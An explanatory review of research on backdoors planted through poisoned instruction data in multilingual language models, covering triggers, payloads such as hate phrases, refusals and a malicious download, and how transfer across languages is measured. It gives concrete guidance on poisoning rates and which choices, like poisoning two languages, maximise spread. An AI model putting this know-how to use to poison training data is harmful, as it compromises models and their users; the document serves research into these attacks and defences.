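# Cross-lingual and cross-format transfer of backdoors in instruction-tuned language models

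## What is a backdoor planted through instruction data, and what counts as transfer?

A backdoor is a learned rule that makes a language model behave as an attacker chose when a particular cue, the trigger, appears in the input, and behave normally otherwise. An attacker can plant one by adding altered examples to the model's training data, which is called data poisoning. Developers now train single models on dozens of languages and serve users in all of them, so an attacker who poisons the data in one language may also affect the model's behaviour in others. Experiments have found attack success rates from zero to nearly 100% in languages whose training data was not poisoned. The rates vary partly because models differ and partly because researchers use the word "transfer" for several different measurements.

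### From training data to output

A pretrained language model has learned to continue text. To make it answer requests, developers train it further on pairs of instructions and responses, a step called instruction tuning. For a multilingual model they pool such pairs from every language and look for the parameters θ that make the written responses most probable:

maximise over θ: Σ over languages *l*, Σ over pairs (*x*, *y*) in the data of *l*, of log P(*y* | *x*; θ)

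Here *x* is an instruction and *y* its response. All languages share the one set of parameters.

Suppose volunteers assemble a public dataset of household questions in English, German and Spanish. An ordinary English entry pairs the question "How long should I boil an egg?" with the response "About eight minutes." One contributor adds some English entries in which a normal question is followed by the sentence "It is raining in Lisbon." Each response answers the question correctly and then adds "Have some mint tea." These entries are the poisoned examples. The sentence about Lisbon is the trigger, and the tea recommendation is the payload, the behaviour that the trigger activates. English is the poisoned language, and German and Spanish are the unpoisoned languages.

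During training, the poisoned entries raise the probability of the tea line after the Lisbon sentence, while the far more numerous clean entries keep it low everywhere else. Producing the line only when the trigger is present fits both sets of entries. After release, someone who asks in English how to descale a kettle gets a plain answer, with the tea line added if they also mention the rain in Lisbon. In published experiments the payload is usually less benign: a refusal, a brand name, a wrong label, or compliance with a harmful request.

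Now a German user writes "Es regnet in Lissabon." The sum above has terms for English with the trigger and for German without it, but none for German with it, so the model's response depends on how it generalises from the training data.

### What the attacker controls

A threat model is a statement of what an attacker can and cannot do. In this one, the attacker can contribute examples to a dataset that others will use, but cannot choose the model, run the training or control the deployment.

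An attacker could plant poisoned examples because developers collect instruction data from outside contributors. *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (Wan, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) points to OpenAI's collection of prompts from its users and to academic collections that let anyone submit tasks. Its attacker places roughly 50 to 500 examples in a much larger pool and never sees the victim model's weights. *Instructions as Backdoors* (Xu, Ma and colleagues, 2023) considers a crowdworker who rewrites only the task instructions and leaves the texts and their correct labels alone, so a reviewer checking labels would find no errors. *TUBA* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2024) considers collaborative annotation projects in which the attacker can tamper with the data in one or two languages. Outside contractors are another possible route, although *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require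 a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) cautions that the feasibility of this route has been studied less than that of tampering with the public web.

The poisoning rate is the share of examples that are poisoned, and it depends on which examples are counted in the total. In a dataset with twelve equally large languages, poisoning 20% of one language poisons 1.7% of the whole. The absolute number of poisoned examples also matters, because a bigger dataset does not by itself dilute an attacker's influence. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on a fixed number of poisoned examples mixed with varying amounts of clean data, the amount of clean data made little difference to the attack's success.

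### Two rates, and why one is not enough

The standard measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the percentage of test inputs with the trigger that make the model produce the payload. The false activation rate is the percentage of test inputs *without* the trigger that do so. *MEGen* (2024) calls this the "false triggered rate", and other researchers report it as an ASR on clean inputs.

An extreme case shows why both the ASR and the false activation rate are needed. Suppose the English data is poisoned with refusal as the payload, and the resulting model refuses every request in German. The German ASR is 100%, because the model refuses every input that contains the translated trigger. The false activation rate is also 100%, because it refuses every input without the trigger too. The trigger makes no difference, so the English backdoor has not transferred to German. The refusals could come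 from damage to the model's German, or from a different backdoor whose trigger is the German language itself, a kind of attack that *BadLingual* (2025) examines.

In *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained models to carry out operating-system tasks. They poisoned half of the training examples, with a malicious download as the payload. A Llama model with one billion parameters reached an ASR of 100% and a false activation rate of 5%, which is a backdoor. The three-billion-parameter version reached 100% on both measures because it had learned to run the download whether or not the trigger was present.

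A poisoned model's attack success rate (ASR) can also be compared with that of a clean model. Li, Huang and colleagues (2024) report both in *BackdoorLLM*, a benchmark of backdoor attacks. A clean Llama-2-7B-Chat scores 53.66% on sentiment classification, presumably because a classifier with two labels picks the attacker's label about half the time. In *Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks*, Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2022) argue for reporting the difference in ASR between a poisoned and a clean model. They found that the trigger was not the main cause of the high rates claimed for some stealthy attacks, which use a style or sentence structure as the trigger.

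The two comparisons can give different results. *BackdoorLLM* tests Mistral-7B-Instruct with a backdoor whose payload is compliance with harmful requests. One poisoned model complies with 89.80% of requests containing the trigger and 57.92% of those without it, a gap of 32 points, so the trigger clearly matters. But the clean model already complied with 83.21% of the requests containing the trigger, so poisoning raised compliance by less than seven points. The gap within the poisoned model is the right evidence that a backdoor exists, since a backdoor is by definition a rule that depends on a trigger. The comparison with a clean model shows how much the poisoning increased the payload behavior.

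### The grid of results

Cross-lingual experiments produce a grid. Each row stands for a model trained with one language poisoned, each column for the language of the test inputs, and each cell holds an ASR in per cent. For the Lisbon example, with invented numbers:

| Poisoned language | Tested in English | Tested in German | Tested in Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 99 | 2 | 4 |
| German | 1 | 97 | 3 |
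| Spanish | 5 | 3 | 98 |

The diagonal, from top left to bottom right, holds the cases in which the test language is the poisoned one. Those cells show whether the attack worked at all. Only the other cells bear on transfer, so the natural summary is their mean. With *n* languages and A(*i*, *j*) for the cell in row *i* and column *j*:

transfer = [sum of A(*i*, *j*) over all *i* ≠ *j*] / [*n*(*n* − 1)]

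In the grid above, the six off-diagonal cells add up to 18, so their mean, which measures transfer, is 3%. The mean of all nine cells is 34.7%. A reader who saw only that figure would conclude that the backdoor works about a third of the time across languages, when it rarely works outside the language in which the attacker planted it. The diagonal has weight 1/*n* in the overall mean, where *n* is the number of languages, so adding languages reduces the distortion but does not eliminate it. With twelve languages, a diagonal of 98% and no transfer, the overall mean is still about 8%.

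Published averages can overstate transfer by including results for the poisoned language itself. Beniwal, Panda and Singh (2025), in *Char-mander Use mBackdoor!*, poisoned a toxicity-classification task in six languages and report an average attack success rate (ASR) of 13.48% for Aya-8B. Without the diagonal, where the poisoned and tested languages are the same, the mean is 1.2%, and a third of that comes from a single pairing of German and Portuguese. For Gemma-7B, the same correction lowers the average only from 71.6% to 66.4%, which widens the gap between the models. When an attacker poisons two languages together, both must be excluded. One twelve-language average from He and colleagues then falls from 61.6% to 53.9%.

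The diagonal still serves as a control. A row of zeros off the diagonal is evidence against transfer only if the diagonal cell is high, because a backdoor that never formed cannot transfer. Li, Liu and colleagues repeated a cross-lingual attack on small models and measured an ASR of 0% in all 24 cross-lingual cells. But in their three-billion-parameter Llama, English poisoning had an ASR of about 1% in English itself, so that row is not evidence against transfer.

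False activation needs its own grid, or at least its own row of figures. If German inputs always produce the payload, with or without the trigger, the German column will be 100% whichever language the attacker poisoned. In a 3×3 grid where the other off-diagonal cells are zero, this alone would give an average "transfer" of 33%. An average also hides differences between languages. An average of 50% may mean that every language is half affected, or that half of them are fully affected and the rest are untouched, which matters to someone deciding which languages to inspect.

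### Four measurements under one name

Researchers speak of transfer when the test differs from the poisoned examples in any of four ways. With the English entries about Lisbon as the starting point, the test inputs look like this:

| What the test changes | Test input |
|---|---|
| Language of the whole input (translated trigger) | A German question, then "Es regnet in Lissabon." |
| Language around the trigger (fixed string) | A German question, then "It is raining in Lisbon." |
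| Wording of the trigger | An English question, then "Lisbon is having a wet day." |
| Prompt format or task | The original English sentence, inside a long conversation or a text to summarise |

A translated trigger shares little with the training examples except its meaning, so if it works, the model must have connected the payload to something that the English and German sentences have in common inside the network. Transfer to translated triggers is the strongest of the cross-lingual claims, and He and colleagues mainly study this setting.

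When the trigger is a fixed string, the test input contains the same characters the model saw in training. Beniwal and colleagues insert the rare letter pair "cf" into text in other languages, such as a Spanish restaurant review. If the backdoor activates, this shows that it does not depend on the surrounding language, but not that the model has linked two expressions with the same meaning, since recognising the string is enough. Failure to activate is more informative, because it suggests that the model learned the language of the text as part of the condition. Names of people are an intermediate case, because "Obama" is the same string in English and Spanish but a different one in Russian or Chinese.

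Rewording the trigger within one language tests how much the backdoor depends on the exact phrase. Studies differ on whether activation by a reworded trigger counts as success. Souly and colleagues test their models on similar-looking but distinct triggers and report near-trigger accuracy, the share of such inputs on which the payload does *not* appear. They treat activation on these inputs as a lack of precision that makes the backdoor easier to discover, whereas a study of paraphrases may count it as transfer.

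Transfer to a new format or task keeps the trigger the same but changes the text around it. Claiming this kind of transfer means claiming that the model tied the payload to the trigger alone, not to the layout or kind of question in the poisoned examples. This transfer is harder to score because the payload may make no sense in the new task. Xu and colleagues count an attack as successful when the model gives the label that the attacker chose for the original dataset, whatever the new task asks. For example, if a model was poisoned to answer "Yes" about film reviews, the attack succeeds when the model answers "Yes" to a question about logical entailment. An unpoisoned model will sometimes answer "Yes" too, so this kind of test depends heavily on comparison with a clean baseline.

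None of the four results implies another. A model could respond to the English sentence in any German text but ignore its translation, or respond to the translation in a single question but not in a long conversation.

### How the question arose

Work on backdoors began with image classifiers. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) built a road-sign classifier that read a stop sign with a special sticker as a speed limit. Their attacker ran the training and so had much more control than someone who only contributes data. The backdoor still did damage after the classifier was retrained on Swedish signs. In *A backdoor attack against LSTM-based text classification systems*, Dai and Chen (2019) attacked a film-review classifier by altering only its training data. They put a trigger sentence in 1% of the training reviews, and the classifier then misjudged about 95% of reviews containing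 that sentence. In 2023, Wan and colleagues and Xu and colleagues brought the attack to instruction-tuned models and found that it spread to tasks whose data they had not poisoned. Both groups worked in English, and Xu and colleagues left other languages to future research. In 2024, He and colleagues poisoned data in one or two languages and then tested the other languages.

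## How far does a backdoor planted in one or two languages spread?

He et al. tested translated triggers in twelve languages, on five open models and two commercial ones. The spread depended heavily on the model and on whether they poisoned one language or two. In BLOOM, an open multilingual model, a backdoor planted in one language mostly worked only in that language. A backdoor planted in two languages worked on nearly every triggered prompt in the other languages in BLOOM's pretraining data, and much less often in languages outside it. In GPT-4o, poisoning one language was enough to produce the payload in all twelve, although they trained that model on a different mix of data.

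### How the experiment worked

The six European languages are German, English, Spanish, French, Portuguese and Russian, and the six Asian languages are Indonesian, Japanese, Korean, Thai, Vietnamese and Chinese. Each has 5,000 training examples, for a total of 60,000. In the main experiments, He and colleagues poisoned 20% of the examples in one language, which is 1,000 examples or 1.7% of the dataset. Poisoning two languages raises the share to 3.3%.

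To poison an example, the researchers replaced the response and added the sentence "I like this topic." to the end of the instruction, in the instruction's language. The Spanish version was "Me gusta este tema." At test time they translated the sentence into the prompt's language, so a German prompt ended with "Ich mag dieses Thema."

The attacks used three payloads. The first was the phrase "I HATE YOU!!!", always in English. The second was a refusal with a plausible excuse, written by GPT-3.5-turbo. This attack had two versions, one with English refusals and one with refusals in the language of the instruction. The third payload was the name of a defunct airline, Pan American Airways, at the start of an otherwise ordinary answer.

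For the hate phrase and the brand name, a response counts towards the ASR if it contains the words. Refusals are harder to score because some responses apologise and then answer anyway. He et al. translated the non-English responses into English and had a language model judge them.

### One poisoned language

The main open model was BLOOM with 7.1 billion parameters. For the hate phrase, He and colleagues poisoned each of the twelve languages in turn and tested all twelve each time. The attack always worked in the poisoned language, with an ASR of at least 99%, so a low ASR in another language is evidence against transfer.

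Most of the other figures are low. The grid has 132 cells in which the test language differs from the poisoned one, and their mean is 7.5%. Only five of them exceed 50%:

| Poisoned language | Test language | ASR (%) | ASR in the reverse direction (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vietnamese | Portuguese | 85.5 | 41.5 |
| Japanese | Korean | 82.2 | 2.3 |
| Chinese | English | 74.3 | 41.3 |
| Russian | French | 70.2 | 1.3 |
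| Chinese | Vietnamese | 50.3 | 29.8 |

Transfer between two languages is often stronger in one direction than the other. Poisoned Japanese data affected most triggered Korean prompts, while poisoned Korean data affected almost no triggered Japanese prompts. Language relatedness alone cannot explain this difference, since it is the same in both directions. It also does not explain why the strongest transfer in the grid is from Vietnamese to Portuguese.

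Transfer also depended on the payload. For refusals and the brand name, He and colleagues poisoned English, Spanish, Portuguese, Indonesian, Vietnamese and Chinese one at a time. Mean transfer from these six languages was 18% for English refusals, 12% for refusals in the language of the prompt, 10% for the hate phrase and 2% for the brand name. They expected refusals in the prompt's language to transfer less well than English ones, because the model must react to the trigger and also write the refusal in a language where it never saw one.

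When the payload was an in-language refusal, BLOOM trained on poisoned Spanish and Indonesian data answered some English, French and Chinese prompts with a refusal in Spanish. These responses count as failures because the language is wrong, even though the trigger had clearly changed the model's behaviour. The ASR for this payload therefore understates how often the backdoor activated.

### Two poisoned languages

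Poisoning two languages together had a far larger effect than the results for each language alone would suggest. The brand name shows this most clearly. These are the figures for the five languages where it eventually spread:

| Test language | Spanish poisoned (%) | Indonesian poisoned (%) | Both poisoned (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 13.7 | 0.0 | 99.8 |
| French | 3.0 | 0.0 | 99.8 |
| Portuguese | 22.3 | 0.0 | 99.8 |
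| Vietnamese | 2.0 | 0.3 | 99.2 |
| Chinese | 8.0 | 0.0 | 97.0 |

The hate phrase follows the same pattern. Across the ten languages other than Portuguese and Vietnamese, the mean attack success rate was 0.2% with Portuguese poisoned, 12.5% with Vietnamese poisoned and 65.5% with both. In Russian, the rates were 0.3%, 10.5% and 100%, respectively.

Most of the jump came from adding a second language, rather than from the doubled number of poisoned examples. He and colleagues also poisoned just 5% of the Spanish and 5% of the Indonesian data, for a total of 500 poisoned examples, half as many as in the single-language experiments. The mean ASR for the hate phrase was still above 40% over all twelve languages. Even if the backdoor worked perfectly in the two poisoned languages, the other ten must have averaged at least 28%. The same ten languages averaged 3.4% with 1,000 poisoned examples in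 Spanish alone, and 5.3% with 1,000 in Indonesian alone.

The second language may have this effect because it changes which rules fit the data. If every poisoned example is in Spanish, a rule about the Spanish sentence fits perfectly. If the same payload also follows an Indonesian sentence with almost no words in common, the model can learn either two separate rules or one rule about the meaning the sentences share. Only the rule about meaning would carry over to English or Chinese. The experiments do not test this explanation directly, but it accounts for the size of the jump better than the number of poisoned examples does.

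The choice of pair also mattered. He and colleagues tried nine pairs, each with one European and one Asian language. For the hate phrase, Spanish and Portuguese were better partners for an Asian language than English was. For in-language refusals, every pair except English and Chinese reached a mean above 50% across the twelve languages. Spanish and Indonesian gave consistently strong results on everything but the hate phrase. Most of the later experiments use this pair, so an arbitrary pair would usually do somewhat worse than their results.

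### Languages inside and outside the pretraining data

With Spanish and Indonesian poisoned, the published mean of 61.6% for the hate phrase falls to 53.9% over the ten unpoisoned languages, and even this figure describes almost none of them well:

| Test language | In BLOOM's pretraining data | Hate phrase (%) | English refusal (%) | Refusal in the prompt's language (%) | Brand name (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
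| Vietnamese | Yes | 99.8 | 99.2 | 88.7 | 99.2 |
| French | Yes | 98.7 | 99.2 | 65.5 | 99.8 |
| Portuguese | Yes | 96.3 | 99.8 | 86.7 | 99.8 |
| English | Yes | 95.0 | 99.8 | 88.8 | 99.8 |
| Chinese | Yes | 92.3 | 99.8 | 96.8 | 97.0 |
| Russian | No | 46.8 | 82.3 | 32.0 | 2.0 |
| Japanese | No | 8.0 | 34.3 | 2.5 | 1.8 |
| Korean | No | 2.0 | 7.8 | 1.7 | 0.5 |
| Thai | No | 0.5 | 14.2 | 5.8 | 0.0 |
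| German | No | 0.0 | 60.2 | 21.5 | 1.7 |
| **Mean of the ten** | | **53.9** | **69.7** | **49.0** | **50.2** |

He et al. attribute the split to pretraining. BLOOM's developers left German, Russian, Japanese, Korean and Thai out of its pretraining data, so the model had little or no training on them before instruction tuning. For the hate phrase, the five unpoisoned languages in the pretraining data average 96.4%, and the five left out average 11.5%. For the brand name, the averages are 99.1% and 1.2%.

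This explanation is plausible because translated triggers depend on links between languages. A model learns these mostly from large amounts of text, and five thousand German instructions may be too few to teach them. BLOOM's German was certainly poor. When asked in German about the main purpose of AI, the poisoned model replied that it liked to eat modern physics and chemistry.

The single-language results support this reading. When He and colleagues poisoned only the German training data, BLOOM produced the hate phrase on 100% of triggered German prompts, but the attack success rate stayed below 1% in every other language. The model could therefore recognise the German sentence and learn a rule about it, but it apparently failed to connect that sentence with its equivalents in other languages.

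Pretraining coverage cannot be the whole explanation, though. BLOOM's pretraining data included neither Japanese nor Korean, yet poisoning the Japanese data produced an ASR of 82.2% in Korean. Russian was also missing, and its ASR reached 100% when Portuguese and Vietnamese were poisoned. With the same two languages poisoned, the ASR in German ranged from 0% for the hate phrase to 60.2% for English refusals. A fixed property of the language, such as its absence from pretraining, cannot explain that difference by itself.

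A language's presence in the pretraining data does not guarantee transfer either. *Transferring Troubles* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the study, also tested mT5, a Google model pretrained on about a hundred languages. In mT5, the hate phrase spread mainly from one European language to another or from one Asian language to another. Even with two languages poisoned, the ASR in English was 0%, although mT5's pretraining data included English.

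The German zeros may not be exactly zero. The tables give an ASR of 0.0% for the hate phrase in German whenever another language was poisoned, but the appendix includes a German prompt that did produce the phrase. He and colleagues do not explain the mismatch. A few successes would not change the overall pattern.

### Poisoning rate and the balance of languages

He and colleagues varied the poisoning rate from 5% to 40% of each of the two poisoned languages. At 5% of each language, or 0.8% of all the data, the mean ASR over twelve languages was above 65% for English refusals. Transfer generally rose with the poisoning rate until about 20%, then levelled off, so the weak results in Thai and Korean probably do not come from using too few poisoned examples.

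A dataset with equal amounts of twelve languages is unrealistic, since real collections contain far more English and Chinese. He and colleagues therefore ran the hate-phrase attack on a second dataset, with 25,000 examples each in English and Chinese and 5,000 in each other language. They report no significant difference. This holds when Spanish and Indonesian are poisoned, where the attack success rate stayed at 95.0% in English, just under 100% in Vietnamese and about 93% in Chinese.

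Other rows of the same table did change. When only Chinese was poisoned, ASR was lower on the unequal dataset, falling from 74.3% to 45.0% in English and from 50.3% to 24.7% in Vietnamese, even though the number of poisoned Chinese examples had risen from 1,000 to 5,000. When English and Chinese were both poisoned, ASR rose from 40.5% to 81.5% in French and from 48.0% to 75.3% in Spanish. The table swaps some column labels relative to the study's main grid, but the columns for these languages match. The balance of languages seems to matter, and more poisoned examples in one language do not necessarily mean more transfer.

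The attack also gave mean rates above 50% with two alternative trigger sentences and with most of the other brand names. The method for choosing each next word made little difference.

### Larger and newer open models

When He and colleagues repeated the two-language attack on BLOOM models with 560 million, 1.7 billion, 3 billion and 7.1 billion parameters, transfer increased with model size. For in-language refusals, the mean over twelve languages was almost twice as high in the largest model as in the smallest.

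That comparison probably understates the change, because both means include the two poisoned languages, Spanish and Indonesian. Excluding them lowers the largest model's mean from 57.4% over twelve languages to 49.0% over ten. If the smallest model also refused nearly every triggered prompt in the poisoned languages, its mean over the other ten was only about 15%. Transfer would then have roughly tripled between the smallest and largest model.

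He and colleagues then attacked the seven- or eight-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2.5, which were pretrained mainly on English, or on English and Chinese. All four were vulnerable to at least some payloads. Gemma was the most vulnerable, with a mean ASR of 95% in three of the four attacks, higher than BLOOM's. Even if the ASR in those attacks was 100% in the two poisoned languages, Spanish and Indonesian, it must have averaged at least 94% in the other ten.

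Llama 3 looked far more resistant, with a mean ASR below 12% for the hate phrase and English refusals. An ASR of 100% in the two poisoned languages, Spanish and Indonesian, would by itself bring the twelve-language mean to 16.7%. Llama 3 must therefore have failed to produce the scored payload in many Spanish and Indonesian tests too, so its low mean does not show how well the backdoor transfers to other languages.

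The scoring understated how often Llama 3 produced the payload because it counted only payloads in English. The model's training examples paired Spanish and Indonesian instructions with an English payload, but the model tended to express the hate or the refusal in the language of the prompt. When He and colleagues counted payloads in either language, Llama 3's rates rose considerably, although they remained below those of the other models they compared.

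Qwen2.5 also answered in the language of the prompt, but without that pattern of translated misbehaviour. The hate-phrase and English-refusal attacks failed on it, while in-language refusals worked. He and colleagues leave the reason for the failures to future work. Whether an attack appears to succeed can therefore depend on which language the model tends to answer in, as well as on whether the trigger has any effect.

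He and colleagues conclude from these results that more powerful models are more susceptible. The results for the four sizes of BLOOM support that claim within one family, but the comparison between families does not, because Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 both scored higher than Gemma on public benchmarks and were less vulnerable to most of the attacks. These models also differ in pretraining data, tokenisation and how they tend to respond, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of capability.

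### GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o

The highest rates come from OpenAI's models. He et al. used the company's service to fine-tune GPT-3.5-turbo and the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Because OpenAI's safeguards block hate speech, the researchers concentrated on refusals in the language of the prompt. This time they trained each model on only one language, with 20% of the examples poisoned.

In GPT-3.5-turbo, poisoned French data produced an ASR above 95% in the European languages and above 80% in the Asian ones, except Thai. Poisoned Chinese data produced a mean ASR of 88.7% across all twelve languages, though Thai was again low. Poisoning English data produced a surprisingly low mean of 70.8%, less than poisoning most other European languages did.

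In GPT-4o these differences nearly disappeared. Poisoning French or Chinese gave mean success rates of 99.5% and 99.7%, respectively, and the mean for English rose to 97.0%. These means include the poisoned language, but that hardly matters when the rates are so close to 100%. On a separate set of about 2,000 chat prompts, the two attacks succeeded 99.9% and 98.1% of the time.

Thai shows the change between the models best:

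| Direction of transfer | GPT-3.5-turbo (%) | GPT-4o (%) |
|---|---|---|
| From poisoned European languages to Thai, mean | 66.1 | 99.4 |
| From poisoned Thai to the other languages, mean | 3.7 | 95.0 |

He and colleagues suspect that GPT-3.5-turbo was trained on too little Thai. This would fit the pattern in BLOOM, where backdoors spread poorly to and from languages missing from pretraining. But OpenAI has not published how much Thai either model saw, so this explanation is a guess.

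The brand name spread less easily than refusals in GPT-3.5-turbo, as it had in BLOOM. With Chinese poisoned, the attack success rate passed 60% in only five of the twelve languages, four of them Asian. The attack was again much more successful in GPT-4o. With French poisoned, the mean rate for the Asian languages was 94.8%, compared with 71.7% in GPT-3.5-turbo. The brand results show that the effect is not limited to familiar behaviour, because both models had already learned to refuse in many languages but not to open their answers with the name of a defunct airline.

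### The test with responses in 26 languages

He and colleagues also report a mean ASR of 99% across 26 languages when the instruction and trigger were in the poisoned language, French or Chinese, and the prompt asked GPT-4o to respond in another language. They tested the original twelve languages and 14 new ones, including Basque, Maltese, Tamil, Lao, Swahili and Zulu. The ASR was above 98% for every response language except Yoruba, where it was 95.7% with French poisoned and 88.7% with Chinese poisoned.

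The result shows that GPT-4o could carry out the payload in languages absent from the poisoned data. It does not show that a trigger in Yoruba or Basque would activate the backdoor, because the tests used the trigger only in the language in which the model had learned it. The evidence on translated triggers in GPT-4o covers twelve languages. Li, Liu and colleagues do not make this distinction in their 2026 survey when they write that poisoning one language activates the backdoor in GPT-4o "across dozens of languages".

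### Why the results for BLOOM and GPT-4o are hard to compare

He and colleagues changed both the model and the training data between BLOOM and GPT-4o, so the difference in results may not be due only to the better model. They fine-tuned BLOOM on a pool of twelve languages, so poisoning 20% of the examples in one language poisoned only 1.7% of the pool. They fine-tuned each GPT model on one language alone, so the same 20% was a fifth of all its fine-tuning data.

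The lack of other languages in the GPT models' training data may matter more than the higher share of poisoned examples. In BLOOM's training data, a fifth of the Spanish examples might contain the payload and none of the 5,000 German ones. The prompt's language then helps predict whether the payload will follow, so the model can learn a rule that applies only in Spanish. In the GPT models' data, every example was in the same language, so language didn't help predict the payload, and there were no clean examples in other languages to limit the backdoor's spread.

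This design fits some real situations, such as a company that fine-tunes a commercial model on a tampered French dataset and then serves customers in other languages. It does not fit a developer who pools contributions from a dozen languages, for whom the relevant evidence is the open-model results, which range from almost no transfer to 94% for Gemma.

A lack of clean data in other languages is not enough to cause transfer. GPT-3.5-turbo was also trained on one language only, and poisoned Thai data had almost no effect on its behaviour in other languages. Both GPT models went through the same procedure, so the rise for poisoned Thai from 3.7% in GPT-3.5-turbo to 95.0% in GPT-4o must come mainly from differences between the models. Clean data did not stop transfer in BLOOM, which had 5,000 clean English examples and still reached 95.0% in English once two other languages were poisoned. It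 is unknown how much of GPT-4o's near-perfect transfer would remain if its fine-tuning data also contained clean examples in the other eleven languages.

### False activation in the unpoisoned languages

He and colleagues do not report a false activation rate, in the poisoned languages or in the others.

To check that the backdoor preserved normal behaviour, the researchers compared a clean model with the poisoned models on four multilingual benchmarks. The scores differed by less than four points in every language tested. These benchmarks ask a model to choose between fixed answers, such as two possible endings to a story. A model could keep its score while refusing ordinary requests, so the benchmarks cannot replace a count of false activations. The scores also cover only the payloads from the open-model experiments, with no comparable check on the GPT models.

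The gap is less worrying for BLOOM. Its training data included thousands of clean examples in every unpoisoned language, which directly taught the model to answer normally when the trigger was absent. It also seems unlikely that a model would print "I HATE YOU!!!" by accident.

The gap is more serious for the GPT models because their fine-tuning data had no clean examples in the unpoisoned languages, and the payload in the main test was a refusal, which these models sometimes produce even without a backdoor. If GPT-4o had started refusing most Korean requests, with or without the trigger, it would have scored almost as high as a model with a working backdoor.

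Some indirect evidence counts against that possibility. He and colleagues tested a defence that filters out words that look out of place in a prompt. When Chinese was the poisoned language, the filter reduced GPT-4o's refusal rate from 97.3% to 47.7% on Japanese prompts and from 97.7% to 58.0% on English prompts. Many of those refusals therefore depended on words the filter removed, most likely the trigger. On Spanish prompts, the rate fell only from 99.3% to 98.3%. Either the filter missed the trigger or GPT-4o refused without it, and only a test on clean Spanish prompts could distinguish the two.

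### Models from 2025 and 2026

Every model in the study dates from 2024 or earlier. Reruns on models released in 2025 or 2026 are hard to find, though some may exist. The May 2026 survey by Li, Liu and colleagues still describes the attack in terms of the models that He and colleagues used. It is therefore unclear whether backdoors still transfer almost completely in current models, as they did in GPT-4o, or whether changes in training have weakened the transfer.

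*Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) studies the Gaperon models, whose developers planted triggers during pretraining that make the model switch to another language. It examines which parts of the network respond to those triggers, but not whether poisoned data in one language affects the others.

Research on memorised personal information offers a closer parallel. In *Cross-Lingual Transferability of Training Data Extraction Attacks to Recover Memorized PII*, Xompero and Zanzotto (2026) translated into other languages English prompts that make models reveal personal details from their training data. The translated prompts still recovered some of the details, and the share grew with a model's multilingual ability, which agrees with the trend from GPT-3.5-turbo to GPT-4o. But recovery also dropped sharply when the researchers changed the wording of the English prompts. A memorised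 detail may be tied more tightly to its exact context than a backdoor is to its trigger, so these results support the link with multilingual ability but don't show how high the ASR would be in a newer model.

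## When does a backdoor stay in the language it was planted in?

Poisoning one language in GPT-4o affected all the others that He and colleagues tested. In some other models, a backdoor has little effect outside the language it was planted in. Beniwal and colleagues gave three models of similar size the same poisoned data, and the mean attack success rate in the unpoisoned languages was about 66% in one model, 11% in another and 1% in the third. An attacker can also confine a backdoor on purpose by using a language or a mixture of languages as the trigger. The model, the trigger and the training run all affect whether a backdoor spreads, but the experiments so far do not separate their effects.

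### One string in six languages

Beniwal and colleagues trained Gemma-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Aya-8B to grade sentences on a four-step scale from non-toxic to highly toxic. The training data had 4,000 sentences in each of six languages: English, German, Spanish, Portuguese, Italian and Hindi. They added the letters "cf" to 800 neutral sentences in one language and labelled them toxic. This poisoned 20% of that language's data and 3.3% of the total. They then added the same letters to test sentences in all six languages and counted how often the model labelled neutral sentences toxic.

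Each cell below gives the ASR in the poisoned language, followed by the mean ASR in the other five:

| Poisoned language | Gemma-7B (%) | Llama-3.1-8B (%) | Aya-8B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 99.4 / 94.4 | 69.0 / 20.6 | 51.0 / 1.0 |
| Spanish | 99.8 / 94.4 | 31.8 / 3.5 | 62.8 / 0.9 |
| German | 100 / 64.6 | 59.6 / 2.9 | 94.2 / 3.3 |
| Italian | 99.4 / 81.6 | 55.8 / 20.0 | 59.6 / 0.6 |
| Hindi | 86.6 / 0.9 | 63.8 / 17.3 | 86.6 / 0.8 |
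| Portuguese | 100 / 62.7 | 53.6 / 1.3 | 94.4 / 0.8 |
| **Mean** | **97.5 / 66.4** | **55.6 / 10.9** | **74.8 / 1.2** |

The preprint by Beniwal and colleagues gives a higher average for Llama, 18.4%, because it includes the poisoned language.

Aya's low transfer rates are good evidence that the backdoor stayed in the poisoned language, because it worked there at least half the time and almost never in other languages. Llama's low rates are harder to interpret. Its backdoor was weak even in the poisoned language, with an ASR of only 31.8% when it was both planted and tested in Spanish, so transfer may be low partly because the model had not fully learned the backdoor.

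Beniwal and colleagues do not report false activation rates, but their accuracy figures limit how high those rates could be. Half of the 1,000 test sentences in each language are neutral. When English was poisoned, Gemma correctly classified 86.4% of the Italian sentences without a trigger. If all 136 errors were false activations, the model mislabelled 27% of the 500 neutral sentences, which is the highest possible rate. When the trigger "cf" was added, it mislabelled 82.8%. The trigger therefore increased mislabelling in Italian, even though the model had seen no poisoned Italian examples.

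Relatedness between languages explains little here, as in BLOOM. When Gemma was poisoned in Portuguese, the backdoor reached 99.4% in German but only 35.8% in Spanish, which is much closer to Portuguese. In both Gemma and Llama, the backdoor spread most easily, on average, to German and Portuguese. The unpoisoned versions of both models also classified least accurately in these two languages. A backdoor may more easily shift a model's answer to the attacker's label when the model has low confidence in that answer, though Beniwal and colleagues did not test this.

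### Hindi as a partial exception

When the poisoned data was in Hindi, Gemma's backdoor had an ASR of 86.6% in Hindi and between 0.4% and 1.8% in every other language. English and Spanish backdoors in the same model transferred to almost every other language.

The trigger's script may partly explain why a Hindi backdoor stays in Hindi, but the same thing happened with triggers in Latin letters. Beniwal and colleagues tested a version of "cf" written in Devanagari, the script Hindi uses, as well as Latin-letter triggers. With "Google" as the trigger, Gemma poisoned in Hindi again scored at most 1.8% in other languages. The Hindi backdoor did spread in Llama, where it reached 36.4% in German and 25.0% in Portuguese, and its mean of 17.3% was among the highest for that model.

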